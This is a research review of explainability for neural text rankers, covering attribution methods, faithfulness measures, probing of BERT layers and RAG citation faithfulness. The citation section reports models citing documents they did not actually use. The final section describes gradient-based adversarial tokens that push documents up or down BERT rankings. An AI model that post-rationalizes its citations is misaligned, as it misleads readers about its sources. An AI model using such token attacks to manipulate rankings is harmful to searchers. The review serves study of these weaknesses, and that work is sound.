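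On MQ2008, Heuss and colleagues compared each method's order of the 46 features with a reference order. RankingSHAP misplaced a feature by 3.8 positions on average, the greedy search with five features by about 15, and a random order by 15.3. The comparison favors RankingSHAP, because the reference is a more precise estimate of the same Shapley values. The greedy search also gives every feature outside its five a value of zero, so it cannot order them.

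*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024), a rival method from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replaces τ with nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most credit for relevant documents near the top. Its attributions therefore show which features make the ranking good, whereas RankingSHAP's show which features keep it the same. Chowdhury and colleagues set out four axioms, including that a feature which never changes the result must get a value of zero, and report that RankingSHAP satisfies none of them. Heuss and colleagues had argued that RankingSHAP inherits the axioms of Shapley values, but the two papers analyze different formulas. In Chowdhury and colleagues' version of RankingSHAP, τ compares the ranker with a surrogate on each masked input, whereas Heuss and colleagues use τ to compare the ranker's ranking on the masked input with its original ranking.

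Chowdhury and colleagues also tested how well the attributions reproduce a BERT ranker's order of ten passages. RankSHAP had a τ of 0.59, RankingSHAP 0.45 and EXS 0.36. The researchers then asked 30 people to order five passages using the attributions. Agreement with BERT was 0.56 for RankSHAP and 0.52 for RankingSHAP. This is a lead of less than 8%, although the paper reports 19.1%. With random attributions, agreement was still 0.23, so people could guess part of the order from the passages alone.

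Correlated features also cause problems for attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ordering of them by importance can be faithful to each trained model, stable across training runs, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. For example, a retrained ranker may rely on TF-IDF where it previously relied on BM25. A faithful ordering would then have to change, so it would not be stable.

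### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues studied three common measures of faithfulness and showed that, for any two of them, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite order. Two of the measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, closely resemble validity and completeness. The third, infidelity, measures how badly the attributions predict the change in a model's score when its input changes. Singh and colleagues' results on MQ2008 already contain such a conflict. For the pairwise ranker, greedy-cover-ε did better than SHAP on validity but worse on completeness.

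Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement will not settle such conflicts, because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims. A list of features may mean "these are enough" or "the result depends on these", and the right test depends on what people use the list for. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which must give every principal reason for the decision. A list chosen for validity alone could fail this requirement by leaving out one factor because a correlated factor stands in for it.

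### Ranking from selected sentences

All these methods try to find out afterwards what a ranker used. Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, instead built a ranker that can use only what its explanation contains. Their system, Select-and-Rank, splits a document into sentences and scores each one for the query with a small network called the selector. A BERT ranker then scores the document from only the 20 highest-scoring sentences.

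The selector and the ranker can learn separately or together. Joint training is harder because the selector's choice is all or nothing. A slight change in a sentence's score usually leaves the same 20 sentences in place, so the training algorithm cannot tell which way to adjust the selector. Leonhardt and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each sentence's weight:

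r = log w + g, where g = −log(−log u) and u is a random number between 0 and 1

Choosing the sentences with the highest r is equivalent to drawing them at random, with larger weights more likely to be drawn. During training, a smooth approximation of this draw gives each sentence a number for how strongly it is selected. BERT reads the selected sentences unchanged, but the algorithm calculates its corrections as if the text had been multiplied by these numbers. It can then use errors in the final ranking to adjust the selector too, without hand-labelled sentences. In actual use, the selector adds no noise and takes the sentences with the highest scores.

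The restriction reduced ranking quality only slightly. The table gives nDCG for the top 20 results on three test collections. Plain BERT processes the beginning of each document, up to its limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Ranker | TREC-DL | Core17 | ClueWeb09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.581 | 0.419 | 0.313 |
| Select-and-Rank, joint training | 0.597 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Select-and-Rank, separate selector (word embeddings) | 0.571 | 0.414 | 0.286 |
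| 20 random sentences | 0.492 | 0.345 | 0.236 |

Neither the gain over plain BERT on TREC-DL nor the lead of joint training over the separate selector is statistically significant. Twenty sentences are also a long explanation. Leonhardt and colleagues chose that number because it roughly fills BERT's input, and ranking quality falls when the selection gets too small. Most selections included text beyond the part that plain BERT reads, yet the two systems ranked about equally well. Documents evidently repeat their relevant content, so here too different parts of the input can suffice.

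In the most convincing test, Leonhardt and colleagues added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to every relevant document, so that a ranker could learn to look for it and ignore the query. The selector gave this sentence the highest score in nearly all cases, so anyone reading the explanations would have spotted the problem. A study with 80 participants provides weaker evidence. People judged a document's relevance about as accurately from 5 to 15 selected sentences as from the full text, and did so faster. This shows only that the selected sentences are useful to people, though Leonhardt and colleagues call it faithfulness.

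Select-and-Rank guarantees that BERT never saw the sentences outside the selection, but it does not explain why the selector, itself a neural network, chose the sentences it did. For the claim "Commodore is ranked above a rear admiral", the selector left out the one relevant sentence in the article on rear admirals, which ended up at rank 23. The explanation shows that BERT lacked this sentence, but not why the selector made the mistake of leaving it out. Leonhardt and colleagues also concede that BERT may use only some of the sentences it receives.

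### Citations that support an answer but did not produce it

In retrieval-augmented generation, the language model often cites the documents that the search step supplies. Unlike Select-and-Rank, which has to use the sentences it selects, the model can cite a document it did not use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a paper from L3S, Amsterdam and Delft, therefore distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct, the search step supplied the document, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

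Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one of the documents it is given says Berlin. The model may take the answer from that document, or it may produce the answer from its training and then cite a document that agrees. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization.

They tested for it with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. Wallat and colleagues then took a short statement that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They ran the model again to see whether it would cite the altered document for the same statement. A few words without context are not evidence,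 so a model that cites faithfully should not cite the altered document because of them.

| Altered document | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the statement appeared again in the new answer. The abstract's figure of up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness is the rate for documents altered to attract a citation, and the rate in normal use may be much lower. The experiment also has no control run showing how often the model would have cited the same relevant documents without the added words. A model may also take its answer from one document and then cite another by matching words, so the result does not prove that the answers came from memory.

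Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with other models and an added control. They found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, which don't depend on whether a model cites the document it used, did no better than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

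*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a citation is faithful. It uses activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another, to find the components that influence what the model cites.

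## Probing and attacking BERT-based rankers

Word lists and feature sets explain particular rankings, but from 2020 the L3S group also studied BERT models more generally. It used probing to test what information their internal representations hold, and adversarial attacks to find how little added text can overturn a ranking.

BERT processes text in 12 layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of all the tokens in the layer below. To probe a layer, researchers freeze the model and train a small decoder to predict some property, such as whether a word is a name, from that layer's vectors alone. If the decoder succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information about the property.

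### Facts in BERT's layers

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, measured how much factual knowledge BERT holds and how much of it survives fine-tuning, which is further training for a task such as ranking. Their facts came from LAMA, a collection of sentences with one missing word that Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. It has four parts:

| Probe set | Sentences | Content | Example |
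|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 34,017 | 41 types of relation | The capital of Germany is … (Berlin) |
| ConceptNet | 12,514 | common sense | Rocks are … (solid) |
| Google-RE | 5,528 | people's births and deaths | Eyolf Kleven was born in … (Copenhagen) |
| SQuAD | 305 | rewritten quiz questions | Nathan Alterman was a … (poet) |

BERT can fill such gaps because its original training consisted largely of guessing hidden words. However, its built-in decoder works only on the last layer, so the procedure needs new ones:

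1. Freeze the model and train a separate decoder for each of the 12 layers, using Wikipedia passages with 15% of the words hidden.
2. Run the model on a LAMA sentence.
3. At each layer, use the decoder to rank the roughly 30,000 words and word pieces in BERT's vocabulary by probability.
4. Count the sentence as correct if the right word comes first.

Wallat and colleagues applied this to pre-trained BERT and to versions fine-tuned for ranking, question answering, entity recognition (finding names in text) and language modelling (further training in predicting hidden words).

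BERT's last layer misses some facts that earlier layers get right. For "Rocky Balboa was born in …", layer 10 of pre-trained BERT ranked "Philadelphia" first, but the last layer ranked it 26th. Of the facts that at least one layer completed correctly, the last layer missed 18% on T-REx and about a third on the other probe sets. The abstract gives a wider range of 17% to 60%, but only fine-tuned models reach the upper end. One question-answering model completed 15% of the T-REx sentences correctly across all its layers but only 6% in its last, which therefore missed 60% of the facts found. Counting a correct answer from any layer gives a model 12 attempts at each sentence, so some of the extra facts may be lucky guesses.

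### What fine-tuning removes

In an extended version, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) compared the models fact by fact. They call a fact forgotten if some layer of pre-trained BERT completes it but no layer of the fine-tuned model does, and new if the reverse holds. The table gives both as percentages of the number of facts pre-trained BERT completed, averaged over the four probe sets. MS MARCO is a large collection of search queries and web passages, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia articles.

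| Fine-tuned for | Training data | Forgotten | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | MS MARCO | 34.75% | 16.5% |
| Language modelling | MS MARCO | 42.25% | 31.25% |
| Language modelling | SQuAD | 23.75% | 21.75% |
| Question answering | SQuAD 1.1 | 55% | 15.75% |
| Question answering | SQuAD 2 | 53.25% | 18.75% |

Every model lost some facts. Training on language modelling added the most new facts, 26.5% on average, compared with 17.25% for question answering and 16.5% for ranking. Language modelling had an advantage because the test also involves guessing hidden words.

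Wallat and colleagues emphasize that the ranker forgot 35% and a question-answering model 53%, but they also call the two hard to compare because the models learned from different data. Comparisons on the same text are more informative. On MS MARCO, ranking caused less forgetting than language modelling, while on SQuAD, question answering caused more than twice as much forgetting as language modelling. The abstract claims that rankers forget the least, but the table shows that language modelling on SQuAD caused less forgetting. The claim is consistent with the 2020 results, in which the ranker had the highest total of any fine-tuned model on every probe set.

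Wallat and colleagues suggest that the ranker kept so much factual knowledge because ranking depends on it. For the query "How do you mow the lawn?", a ranker has to connect mowing with types of grass and lawnmowers. But training for ranking may just have changed BERT less than training for question answering did, which would preserve facts whether or not the ranker uses them. This simpler explanation fits another of their measurements, in which the ranker with a retrained decoder predicted hidden words in ordinary Wikipedia text about as well as pre-trained BERT, while the question-answering models did much worse.

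### Probing for ranking concepts

In *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, a 2023 paper for the European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR), Wallat, Beringer and colleagues probed for concepts more closely related to ranking than facts such as the capital of Germany. They trained decoders on 40,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO and compared pre-trained BERT with two BERT rankers, one for passages and one for whole documents.

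| Concept | What the decoder predicts | Best layer | Easier to decode after training for ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | BM25 score, in ten bands | 5 or 6 | yes, mainly in the passage ranker |
| Semantic similarity | similarity of the averaged word embeddings of query and passage, in ten bands | 4 | slightly |
| Named entities | which words are names | 4 | no |
| Coreference | whether "trump" in the query and "the former president" in the passage are the same person | 6 | yes |

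Accuracy is a weak measure of how well a layer encodes a concept, since a decoder with enough examples may learn much of the task by itself. The study therefore also measured how quickly the decoder learns. It trains on a tiny part of the data, predicts the next part, trains on both, and so on. The better the predictions, the fewer bits it takes to record the correct labels:

compression = N · log₂ C / bits needed with the decoder's predictions

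Here N is the number of labels and C is the number of classes. With ten bands, each label takes 3.32 bits without a decoder, so 10,000 labels take about 33,200 bits. If the predictions reduce this to 16,600 bits, the compression is 2. For BM25, the passage ranker was only slightly more accurate than pre-trained BERT, but its compression was clearly higher.

Wallat and colleagues then tried to build a better ranker from these results. They trained BERT to rank from its last layer and, at the same time, to predict one of the concepts from a layer of their choice. The table shows nDCG for the top ten results on two years of the TREC Deep Learning test collection:

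| Additional task | Layer | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| BM25 | 6 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| BM25 | 12 | 0.659 | 0.668 |
| Named entities | 4 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Named entities | 12 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Semantic similarity | 4 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Semantic similarity | 12 | 0.669 | 0.683 |

The gains are small, and only the 0.705 result is statistically significant. Training at the layer chosen through probing clearly worked better for BM25, but the choice of layer made no consistent difference for the other two concepts. The largest gain came from named entities, the only concept that ordinary training for ranking had not made easier to decode.

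### Removing information from the model

The main objection to probing is that a model may not use the information a decoder can extract from it. Wallat and colleagues concede this. All four concepts were also harder to decode in the last layer, which supplies the ranking score, so the probes do not show what the score depends on.

The group's reply was to remove the information and see whether the search results got worse. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, did this with TCT-ColBERT, a BERT-based model that turns the query and the passage into separate vectors and compares them. For a numeric property such as the BM25 score, let X be the matrix of a layer's vectors and y the list of scores. The method finds the direction w in which the vectors vary with the score, and projects every vector so that nothing in that direction remains:

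w = Xᵀy  P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

If w is (3, 4), for example, the vector (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to w. A linear decoder can no longer predict the score from the altered vectors, which then pass through the remaining layers. Any drop in nDCG indicates that the model was using what the projection removed.

Decoders could extract all six properties that Wallat and colleagues tested, but removing semantic similarity or coreference had no substantial effect on retrieval. Removing information about BM25, word importance, or question type lowered retrieval quality, mostly in layers 9 to 11. Named entities mattered in almost every layer, though this may be partly because the intervention removed eight directions for them, compared with one for BM25.

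The experiment confirms the objection, because two of the properties were decodable but apparently unused. However, the method removes only information that a linear decoder can find. A more flexible decoder extracted noticeably more about coreference, so the model may use that information in another form. TCT-ColBERT also differs from the rerankers in the ECIR study, which process the query and passage together.

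### Tracing the signal through a reranker

Newer work on rerankers traces the signal from one component to the next. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied a reranker based on MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT. They ran it on pairs of nearly identical documents, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. They then copied the activations of one attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) from one run into the other, kept the rest fixed, and measured how the score changed.

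They found 13 heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, that match query words with identical or similar words in the document. When they replaced the output of these heads with its average, the mean score of the documents with the extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. Another group of heads collects the matches and gives more weight to rare words. The information about rarity comes from the model's word embeddings, and editing it changed the scores largely as expected.

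These parts resemble BM25, except that they also count similar words. A linear formula built from them had a median correlation of 0.84 with the reranker's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25 itself. At least one reranker therefore uses the kind of matching information that the ECIR probes could decode but could not show to be in use. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained. Lu and colleagues mention knowledge from pre-training as one possible source of this remaining variation, but whether rerankers use the facts that BERTnesia found is still an open question.

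The mechanism may also differ between models. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) compared the MiniLM reranker with two larger BERT-based ones. In general, the attention heads match identical words up to the middle layers and words with similar meanings in the last ones. The result collects in the query's tokens and reaches the token that supplies the score only at the end, which may be why concepts such as BM25 are hard to decode from that token. But MiniLM seems to rely on signs that a passage is irrelevant, whereas the two BERT models rely on signs that it is relevant.

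### A few words that overturn a ranking

Anand and colleagues note that a BERT ranker directs much of its attention to punctuation and other tokens that carry little information, and that this might make it easier to attack. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) tested such attacks in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*. They fine-tuned BERT on web pages from ClueWeb09 and on MS MARCO passages. Then, in ranked lists of 100 documents, they added a few tokens to documents in the top 50 to lower their rank, or to documents in the bottom 50 to raise it.

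The attack needs access to the ranker's parameters. It starts with placeholder tokens and uses the gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in a token's embedding x. For every token in the vocabulary, with embedding v, it estimates the effect of a swap:

change in score ≈ (v − x) · gradient at x

The attack tries the most promising token combinations and repeats the search until the score stops improving. A local attack chooses tokens for one query and document, while a global attack looks for one set of tokens that works for all queries.

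Three tokens were enough, on average, to lift an MS MARCO passage from the bottom half of the list into the top three, or to send a highly ranked one into the last few places. The longer ClueWeb09 documents were harder to move, but five tokens still produced about 80% of the largest possible shift. Randomly chosen tokens had much less effect. Tokens at the start of a document moved it much further than tokens in the middle, at the end or in random places. Wang and colleagues suspect that BERT rankers treat opening words as more relevant, but did not test this.

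When the attack promoted documents, about half the tokens it chose were words from the query. Other tokens recurred across unrelated queries. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" raised documents for many different searches, and "acceptable", "competition" and "rayon" lowered them. Words about nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine came up on both datasets. The recurring words were not especially frequent in the documents or closely associated with the relevance labels, so a simple shortcut in the training data doesn't explain them. The preferences may come from the BERT model that both rankers started from, but they may also reflect the ClueWeb09 queries, many of which concerned these topics.

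The rankers' scores therefore depend partly on words unrelated to the query. This also matters for evaluating other explanations. Lyu and Anand showed that inserting Multiplex's explanation words moves a document up, but inserting "tornadoes" can do the same for queries unrelated to the weather. The attacks don't show how much such words affect ordinary rankings, because few real pages begin with a string of unrelated words. Deleting "acceptable" from pages where it occurs naturally and ranking them again would be a more direct test.

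Wang and colleagues tested only BERT-base, so newer rankers may or may not share the weakness. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) describes rerankers that generate their answer with a large language model as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. That is a different weakness, because the search engine's operator writes the prompt, while anyone who publishes a web page can choose its opening words.
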